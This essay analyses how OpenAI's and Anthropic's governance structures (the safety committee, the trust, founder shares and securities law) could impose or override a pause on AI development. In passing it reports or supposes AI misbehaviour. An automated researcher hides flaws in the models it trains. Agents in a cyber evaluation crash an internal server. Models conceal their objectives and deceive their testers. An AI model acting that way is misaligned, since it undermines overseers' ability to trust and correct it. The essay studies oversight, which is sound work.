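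Under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests or anything else, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh a loss to stockholders against public safety and decide that safety matters more. A stockholder who sued over a genuine safety pause would be objecting to directors following this rule, and the certificate protects directors and officers from liability for following it or helping others to follow it.

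However, the rule does not require directors to be cautious. A director could vote against a pause out of a sincere belief that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds AGI before a less careful rival. Directors can also consider money when it serves the mission. A director who opposed a pause because SoftBank would lose billions would be breaking the rule, but one who opposed it because OpenAI might run out of cash and leave the field to others probably would not be. Outsiders would struggle to tell which of these reasons was behind a director's vote.

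The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, holds the power to overrule management. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California agreement also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

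Two further commitments bear on a pause:

- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, with no fixed number of days. The agreement does not require separate notice when the committee halts a model or decides not to.
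- The company must use the principles in OpenAI's charter to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

The charter's promise amounts to another pause pledge, but an unusually demanding one because OpenAI would have to help a competitor win. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding on the company. OpenAI has not explained how it would decide whether a rival qualified.

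### Whether the committee can stop research

A release pause would not stop OpenAI from using an automated researcher internally, so it matters whether the committee can halt more than releases.

The wording of the agreements mostly supports a power wider than blocking releases. The committee oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and the word "development" would add little if the committee could only stop releases. The approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security" and does not mention releases. The rule about considering only the mission applies to all the committee's decisions, so once the committee had acted on a research question, directors could not avoid the rule by calling the question commercial. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also provides for halting development, not just release, at the critical level for AI self-improvement.

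The company could still argue for a narrower reading. The agreements name only one kind of stop, halting a release, and "up to and including" can mean that this is the strongest measure available. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and the little that outsiders know about the committee's practice concerns releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions or requests for data had led to delays on many other occasions.

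OpenAI has also written a second, weaker set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It largely covers models that customers use and omits the commitment to stop development at a critical level, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with California's AI safety law, and it can face penalties under that law for breaking the framework. The commitment to stop, which is the one most relevant to automated research, is in the first set of rules, which doesn't carry those penalties.

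Two documents could probably settle the question: the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither, although it had to give the contract to California's attorney general. The public wording better supports the wider reading, but no one has tested that reading.

Even the wider power would be awkward to use against research automation. An approval right works best when someone has to ask for approval, as before a launch or a large training run. But automation can also advance through many small decisions, such as letting agents run longer experiments or having people check their work less often. Unless the committee set a limit in advance, it might never be asked to approve those decisions.

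The company's own board can stop any research under its ordinary authority to run the business, so the exact limits of the committee's power matter only when the committee wants a halt and the board does not.

### From a finding to an order

Suppose tests in 2028 show OpenAI's automated researcher hiding flaws in the models it trains. The staff who run the tests tell the company's internal safety group, which advises management. Someone then tells Kolter. The committee meets, concludes that training has to stop, and either refuses to approve the next run or requires a halt as a safety measure. The company must comply under its contract, so its chief executive tells the research managers to shut down the runs.

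If the chief executive refused, the company's board could dismiss him. If the board supported him, the Foundation could replace the board. These legal powers extend from the committee down to the staff, but people at several levels could refuse to use them or comply with them.

The committee first has to hear about the danger. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and must receive the information its directors receive, but this wouldn't help if management told the directors nothing. The Foundation can also ask for access to the company's research and staff, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them. If the two sides disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong formal right, but as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's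 members are part-time directors. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how early information could fail to reach the committee. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

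The overlap between the boards is another weak point. When the restructuring closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company's board rejected a halt and the committee asked the Foundation's board to replace the company's board, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help an honest director notice the conflict but does not eliminate it.

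The boards have become slightly less alike since then. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both. Vince heads the financial company BNY, and both men run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. He observes the company's board without a vote. Kolter therefore has a colleague on the committee who knows the technical subject well and has no duty to the company's stockholders. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

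Stockholders could also try to remove directors who supported a pause. As Fried and Reiter read the certificate, this takes two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation, and stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. If votes followed shares, removal would have required the agreement of holders of about 49% of the company when the restructuring closed. Microsoft alone held more than a third of the stock outside the Foundation, so it could have blocked any such removal. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power is weak, which seems right, although a director might still prefer to avoid a removal attempt.

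Stockholders have no power over the committee, because its members sit on the Foundation's board and that board chooses its own members. But the Foundation's other directors could appoint a different chair, since the agreements named Kolter only as the first one. They could also narrow the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general.

### Who could make OpenAI comply

If the Foundation's directors ignored a danger or let the company override their committee, the attorneys general could take them to court. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

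Lawsuits like this are slow. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but the attorney general would first have to learn about the problem and find experts who could explain it. The agreements provide for meetings quarterly with the company's senior staff and twice a year with members of the Foundation's board, but the company could do a lot of training between quarterly meetings. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, means or political influence to enforce the mission effectively.

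Private lawsuits look less promising still. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman for abandoning its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for his claims (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

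Musk's claims failed because he sued too late, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. The verdict therefore left the restructuring in place without approving it, and it gives no guidance on what the mission requires or how far "safety and security" extends. Because the delay was Musk's own, the verdict should not prevent an attorney general from enforcing the 2025 agreements.

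### Guardians who do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter worry at least as much that the Foundation would halt OpenAI's work as that it could not or would not. They call its directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors cannot dismiss such guardians for losing money, and it is hard to reward them for serving humanity well because nobody can measure how well they do so. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may therefore cause "double trouble" by hurting investors and also bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

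Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors lost their fight with Unilever over sales in Israel. Those directors held nine of the 11 board seats and chose one another, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

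The 2021 dispute began over sales in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law did not let the local licensee refuse customers there while serving the rest of the country, so he would have had to stop selling everywhere in Israel. After the board's announcement, at least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee ended up owning the business in Israel and was better off than before the dispute. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands. The new parent company imposed term limits that forced out the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Some former directors are challenging these changes in court.

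The case is convincing evidence that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but weaker evidence of how much they cost investors. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it had also published disappointing results, and rising commodity prices were hurting its margins. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He generalizes from only three companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. He and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 as the second failure.

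Other foundations have controlled large companies without such crises. The trust behind the chocolate maker Hershey and the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk both appoint directors and answer to no investor. Fried and Reiter think these examples should not reassure OpenAI's stockholders. Hershey's trust needs dividends to pay for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs them mostly to pay for research and charity, so both want roughly what other stockholders want. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable project because it is dangerous.

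Other critics expect the Foundation to do too little. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was overstated even then, given the attempt to remove Altman, and Kolter's testimony has since weakened it further. But the public does not know when the committee delayed those two models, for how long or why. A short delay to collect more test results would be weak evidence that the committee would stop the company's main research program.

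OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The Foundation also has money at stake. If a pause reduced OpenAI's value by 3%, a $200 billion holding would lose about $6 billion that could have gone to charity. Its warrant for extra shares pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The certificate forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety issues, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could argue that money for the Foundation serves the mission, because the Foundation would spend it to benefit humanity.

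Fried and Reiter do not expect the Foundation to repeat the events of 2023 soon, and some of their reasons support the critics. OpenAI presumably chose new directors it expected to behave differently from the old ones. Rivals have caught up, so slowing OpenAI alone would do less good. Profits now give the directors more to spend on causes they favor. And if the committee halted a project, the project's best engineers could take their knowledge to another company or start their own.

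In that last case, OpenAI's investors would lose a valuable project, and the dangerous research would continue somewhere without a safety committee. None of the commitments to the attorneys general would stop engineers from resigning, so a halt would last only if enough of the staff thought it was justified.

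## Anthropic's trust, founders and public stockholders

One nonprofit appoints every director at OpenAI, while Anthropic divides that power between two small groups. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the seven directors, and the company's co-founders elect the other three. Investors who bought stock in Anthropic's November 2026 public offering normally have no say in either choice. Whether a pause lasts therefore probably depends on the trustees, the founders and, in some disputes, the employees.

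### The trust as designed in 2023

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but stockholders at most PBCs can vote out directors who do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes PBC status as a baseline, to which the company added a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, sets out the trust's terms, which the three helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, with very little financial value but with the right to elect directors. The trustees could choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Five trustees would serve one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first group, and the trustees would then choose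 their successors in consultation with the company.

The trustees have to make sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although the company may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps. For example, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* requires five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), mentions that notice is also required before the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees would not learn from either kind of notice that Anthropic was about to let AI agents train its next model, so they would have to know to ask.

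The lawyers included three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this stockholder override a "failsafe" that protected stockholders, and its critics call it a "kill switch". The required supermajority would grow over time, because the lawyers thought the company's commitment should become firmer as its technology became more powerful.

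Anthropic did not publish the percentages, which made the trust hard to judge. If 60% of the votes were enough, a few large investors could have dismissed the trustees for supporting a pause, but if 95% were needed, the override would have been almost impossible to use. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the override as a reason to doubt the trust's power. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter noted that the full details were still not public.

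### The trustees and their record

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the group that month. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic chose as an expert in law and international affairs, had already joined and left.

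None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, a former trustee and one of the first five, is known for such work, but he now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. That seems fair, and it could matter in a dispute about a pause, because the trustees might have to decide whether to believe Anthropic's researchers about a technical danger. Stubbs and Fontaine have, however, advised governments on security.

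So far the trustees have mostly appointed directors, and they are not known to have removed one. According to loops, they had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former General Motors finance chief Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan to the board by early October. Their fourth seat, empty since the software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May, was still unfilled in late October. If they leave one seat empty for five months in an ordinary year, they might struggle to replace several directors during an emergency.

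The trustees also have a direct power under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough to go ahead with a model. But *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points out that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already makes the risk unavoidable. A company that thought it pointless to pause alone would probably make that argument, so the trustees could refuse their approval just when they most wanted a pause. However, this right is in a company policy, which is usually much easier to change than a charter.

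According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted. Apart from the Risk Reports, they mainly have to work through the directors they elect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, was therefore too broad in saying that the trust can stop company decisions.

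### What Anthropic sold to the public

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The article put the amount raised at $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. The total later rose to $91.6 billion, presumably because the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

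*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to raise about $117 billion after fees, including the private sale to suppliers and other companies. Google's purchase supplied about $10 billion of this. In return, the amount Anthropic could later ask Google for fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. The later money came with conditions, so the exchange left Anthropic a little better prepared for a pause.

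The share price had dropped to $88.91 by the close on 20 November. The drop cost Anthropic nothing, because investors were trading with one another. If the price fell after a pause, the company would still keep the cash it had raised, but it would get less from selling new shares, and its employees' stock would be worth less.

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to vote from the right to share in profits.

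| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
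| T | The LTBT | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was planning extra votes for its founders to help insulate them from outside stockholders. The new Class F stock consists of one share, whose 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock. That share decides general stockholder votes, including elections for the three seats that the trust does not fill. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

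The founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so while all seven remain, any four can control it. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also hold Class A shares, so they would still have some influence. Dario Amodei would have a little more than the others because he votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

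Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the 20 November price. If a pause cut that price by a fifth, each would lose about $4 billion on paper. All the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which reduces their personal loss but could also tempt them to keep the price high for the causes they support.

### Whether the stockholder override survives

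Shortly before the listing, loops examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. The certificate allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic filed that agreement on 26 October with its registration statement.

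Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. His summary does not give the majorities they would need. If a supermajority of employees is required, narrow support among them for Amodei over the trustees might not be enough. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, also found that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

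The trust can still be overruled, but public stockholders probably cannot do it alone. Even if every holder of Class A stock voted the same way, they would have only 49.9% of the general vote, less than any supermajority. They would need the founders either to join them or to fail to form a majority. This conclusion would be wrong if the override vote excluded the Class F share, as the trust agreement does when it sets the minimum holding investors need to enforce the trust in court.

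To meet that minimum, Sharma reports, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares. If all of these carried votes, 10% would cost about $140 billion at the offer price. The true figure is lower because Class N shares do not vote, but few investors could afford it. Somebody who bought stock at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the agreement. If the trustees ignored their duties and the founders were content with that, outside investors could probably do little about it.

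Anthropic's managers and employees also have a say over one of the trust's four seats on the board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, one of the trust's directors is "designated". When the trustees choose that director, or remove one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that committee's work, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group chooses most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust chooses most of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption has allowed a founder to help decide whether the trust gets the directors it wants.

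In a serious disagreement, the trustees can count on freely filling only three seats, the same number as the founders. Control of the board could then depend on the designated director and, if the trustees wanted to replace that person, on the employees.

### The board wants a pause and public stockholders object

The board wins this dispute. Public stockholders cannot order it to resume training, because Delaware law leaves that decision to directors, and they cannot replace the directors. Even if 90% of the Class A votes supported unseating a director the founders had elected, that would be only 44.9% of the general vote, and the founders could defeat the attempt with the Class F share.

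Public stockholders would do better if the founders were divided, because the Class F share would then follow the Class A vote. They could win all three of the seats that the founders normally fill. But the trust would still choose the other four directors, who could vote 4–3 to continue the pause.

Amazon and Google supply both money and chips, but they could not help much. Their Class N shares have no vote, and Anthropic's agreement with Amazon limits Amazon's stake to 12%. Unhappy investors could sell their stock, and could sue if they held enough of it, but a court would be unlikely to overrule a well-prepared board.

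### The trustees want a pause and the founders object

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to stop training. They would first try to persuade the directors, who must use their own judgement. Four directors could vote for a pause over the founders' objections and replace Amodei as chief executive if he refused to carry it out.

If the trustees' directors refused to pause, the trustees could replace three of them. The three founder-elected directors would presumably oppose the pause, although one of them, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital and might disagree with the founders. The designated director would then decide. If that director also opposed a pause, the trustees could try to install somebody else. If the nominating committee refused, the employees would vote.

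An empty trust seat would help the founders, because the six remaining directors could split evenly. Under the certificate that loops described, the chief executive could break the tie if he were a director with no conflict of interest. A disagreement about safety would not normally count as a conflict, so if that rule is still in force, Amodei could defeat a pause until the trustees filled the seat.

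The founders therefore have the advantage as long as the employees support them. If the employees supported the trustees, the trustees could win the seat and then the vote. It is hard to predict which side the employees would take. Many of them hold stock that a long pause could make less valuable. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a social mission. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Altman, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic's employees may be unusually worried about AI, and the company's own safety researchers might be the ones asking for the pause.

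The trustees could also refuse to approve a Risk Report. This would be quicker than replacing directors, and employees would have no formal role in the decision. But if management went ahead anyway, the trustees would again need four votes on the board. Sharma argues that investors should ask how Anthropic would settle such a disagreement, and recommends that AI companies write down in advance who can impose a pause and who can override one.

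### The founders want a pause and the trustees do not

The trustees could plausibly oppose a pause that the founders wanted. A trustee with a background in national security might fear that a pause would let China take the lead, which is one of Amodei's objections to stopping. Trustees also have to consider Anthropic's commercial success, and they might think the founders were panicking.

The founders would almost certainly succeed in pausing, at least for a while. Amodei runs the company and could stop the training runs the same day. To restart them, the trustees would need four directors willing to order him directly or dismiss him, and the founders and employees could again contest the designated seat. The trustees' right to withhold approval from a Risk Report would not help them, because it can only stop Anthropic from going ahead.

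Even with four votes, the trustees might not be able to make Anthropic resume its research. Several founders are senior researchers, and they and their colleagues could resign, leaving the company without many of the people who know how to train its next model.

A pause the founders support is therefore very secure, but one they oppose needs the trustees, at least four directors and probably the staff to agree.

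### Relying on seven founders

The founders' control makes it easier for Anthropic to pause. Unlike most chief executives of listed companies, Amodei could announce a six-month pause and keep his job even if the share price fell by half, provided that the trust's directors supported him or were divided.

It also makes safety depend on a few people who have spent years building the company and believe that it should be at the frontier. The founders may come to share a mistaken view, especially because their careers and reputations all depend on Anthropic. Even fewer people could end up deciding, because the Class F share ends only after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could control the share, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister.

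The trust was meant to provide more independent judgement. Its trustees do not own Anthropic stock, but the company chose the first trustees and still has a say in who replaces them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

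Fried and Reiter think an override makes trustees less likely to harm investors but also more likely to do too little for the mission. Trustees who expect to be overridden may not oppose the company at all. This is plausible, but the lack of known confrontations at Anthropic is weak evidence for it, because the trustees may have agreed with the company's decisions or settled their disagreements in private.

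Fried and Reiter wrote six months before the listing, when they understood that a supermajority of stockholders held the override. If the founders and employees now hold it, the trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the company's own leaders. The trustees could support the founders in an expensive pause with little risk of losing their positions. They would face more risk if they tried to restrain founders who wanted to go faster, which is when the public would most need an independent trust.

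The change also weakens the protection that Fried and Reiter thought an override gave investors. Fried complained to Fortune that the directors of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever they wanted and "couldn't easily be removed". Public stockholders could now say much the same about Anthropic's founders and trustees. They bought the shares anyway, which suggests that investors will give up control of an AI company when they expect it to grow quickly. Investors are also used to founder control. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter.

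When enough founders have left, the Class F share will disappear, and public stockholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. Anthropic will then divide the board into three groups with three-year terms, so that investors cannot replace all of those directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. But if the override depends on the general vote, public stockholders could take over the founders' role in it, and trustees who wanted a pause would again have to worry about the market.

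## What investors are told, and lawsuits after a pause

Public stockholders cannot vote out the people who control Anthropic, but they can sue if the company misled them when they bought their shares. The court would compare what the company had told investors with what it knew at the time, rather than decide whether a pause was wise. A board that wants to be free to pause therefore has to consider what the company tells investors long before any pause.

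### What Anthropic told buyers about automated research

Before a company sells stock to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and lists the risks of owning the stock. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Six of its nine safety risk factors concerned the AI itself and covered dangers including recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (虎嗅网, 2026).

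Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It warned that if those models behaved in ways it did not intend, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

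A week later, Anthropic wrote in its first amendment that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. Anyone who bought the stock that month could therefore have read that the company might soon cross one of its thresholds for automated research.

Anthropic's intentions are less clear. Mowshowitz's conclusions about "closing the loop" and about slowing down only with the rest of the industry are paraphrases, and they go further than the passages that Nolan and Rijo quote. In those passages, Anthropic describes research automation as a fact and a danger but does not promise to complete it. The difference would matter in a lawsuit because a judge would read Anthropic's own words.

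Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its safety precautions could slow its progress relative to competitors, and it stated the directors' balancing duty on the cover. An investor who later complained that Anthropic had put safety first would therefore have trouble claiming not to have been warned.

### When silence or a statement becomes misleading

Investors can sue only over material facts, which the US Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) as facts that a reasonable investor would very probably consider important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts decide whether a possible event, such as a pause still under discussion, is material by weighing how likely it is against how much it would matter. If Anthropic's directors saw a 10% chance of a pause that would cut the company's value by 30%, the expected loss would be 3%, or about $45 billion at the 20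 November share price. The possible pause could then be material before the board had decided anything.

Plaintiffs would also have evidence that people outside the companies care about a slowdown. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges to slow development unsettled some of their startup customers in September 2026.

A company may still withhold many material facts for a while. Investors who sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, must prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use one part of this rule to sue over pure silence. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A company would therefore be fairly safe if it said nothing about its next model,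 but not if it praised the model's progress without mentioning that training had stopped.

Companies must correct a statement that they discover was false when they made it. Some federal appeals courts also recognize a narrow duty to update a statement that was true at first but has become misleading, though at least one has rejected that duty.

### Liability for the prospectus

Buyers in a public offering have a stronger claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, because they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable if its registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. Directors and the banks that sold the stock are also liable unless they show they investigated properly.

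Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). A pause the board chooses in 2027 cannot make the prospectus false in hindsight. But if Anthropic's leaders had already decided by 18 November on the six-week training delay that Amodei announced at the end of that month, a buyer could argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. The argument would be stronger if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic had told investors it would not slow down alone. However, six weeks is short, and the buyer would have to show that the delay was important.

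The buyer would also need a loss that Section 11 covers. Damages are measured from the price the buyer paid or the $83 offer price, whichever is lower. At the 20 November close of $88.91, buyers who still held their shares had nothing to claim, even if they had paid $111.50 when trading opened. If the price fell to $70, they could claim at most $13 a share. Anthropic announced that the offering closed with 1.127 billion shares sold, so total damages could reach about $14.7 billion. The company could reduce that by proving that something other than the misleading disclosure caused part of the fall.

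Section 11 claims will get harder to bring. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court required investors to show that their own shares came from the registered offering. Proving this becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling older shares on the same exchange. Investors also cannot bring these claims more than three years after the offering.

### How a warning protects a company that pauses

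Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in 1995. A listed company that predicts a model launch or next year's revenue is generally protected from private suits if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. For those statements, companies rely on a similar but less certain doctrine that judges developed, under which a specific warning can make a forecast too tentative to mislead anyone.

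The warning is useful only if it describes what later happens. A company could write that it may stop training its largest models indefinitely for safety reasons, even if its competitors continue, and that its revenue and share price could fall sharply. An investor who bought shares after reading that could hardly argue that the company had promised to keep going. A general statement that safety work may cause delays would cover a six-week postponement fairly well, but would be much weaker cover for a two-year halt.

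Companies cannot use a warning to hide something that has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and kept referring investors to its earlier warnings that such problems could occur. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could not safely keep telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research once it had met that threshold.

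In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can also be liable for an honest opinion in a registration statement if the statement leaves out facts that undercut the basis for that opinion. For example, if a company wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate when its safety team had just told the board otherwise, buyers could sue over the omission.

### A pause in the middle of a quarter

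Suppose a listed AI company's stock trades at $100. In January the chief executive tells investors to expect a new model by summer. On 15 February the board stops the training run, the company's largest, because the model has been deceiving the people who test it.

Federal law does not require a company to announce a pause the day it happens. The SEC lists events that a company must report within four business days, and stopping a research project is not one of them. Ending a major computing contract early would usually be on the list, as would deciding to write down the value of expensive equipment. Nasdaq also expects its listed companies to disclose material news promptly, but investors generally cannot sue over a breach of that rule.

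Waiting to announce the pause is risky because a court might find that the company had a duty to update its January forecast. Most lawyers would advise announcing the pause within days. Until then, the company should not sell or buy back its own stock, and directors and employees who know about the decision must not trade the stock. If an executive deliberately tells an investor who has not agreed to keep the news secret, the company has to announce it publicly at the same time.

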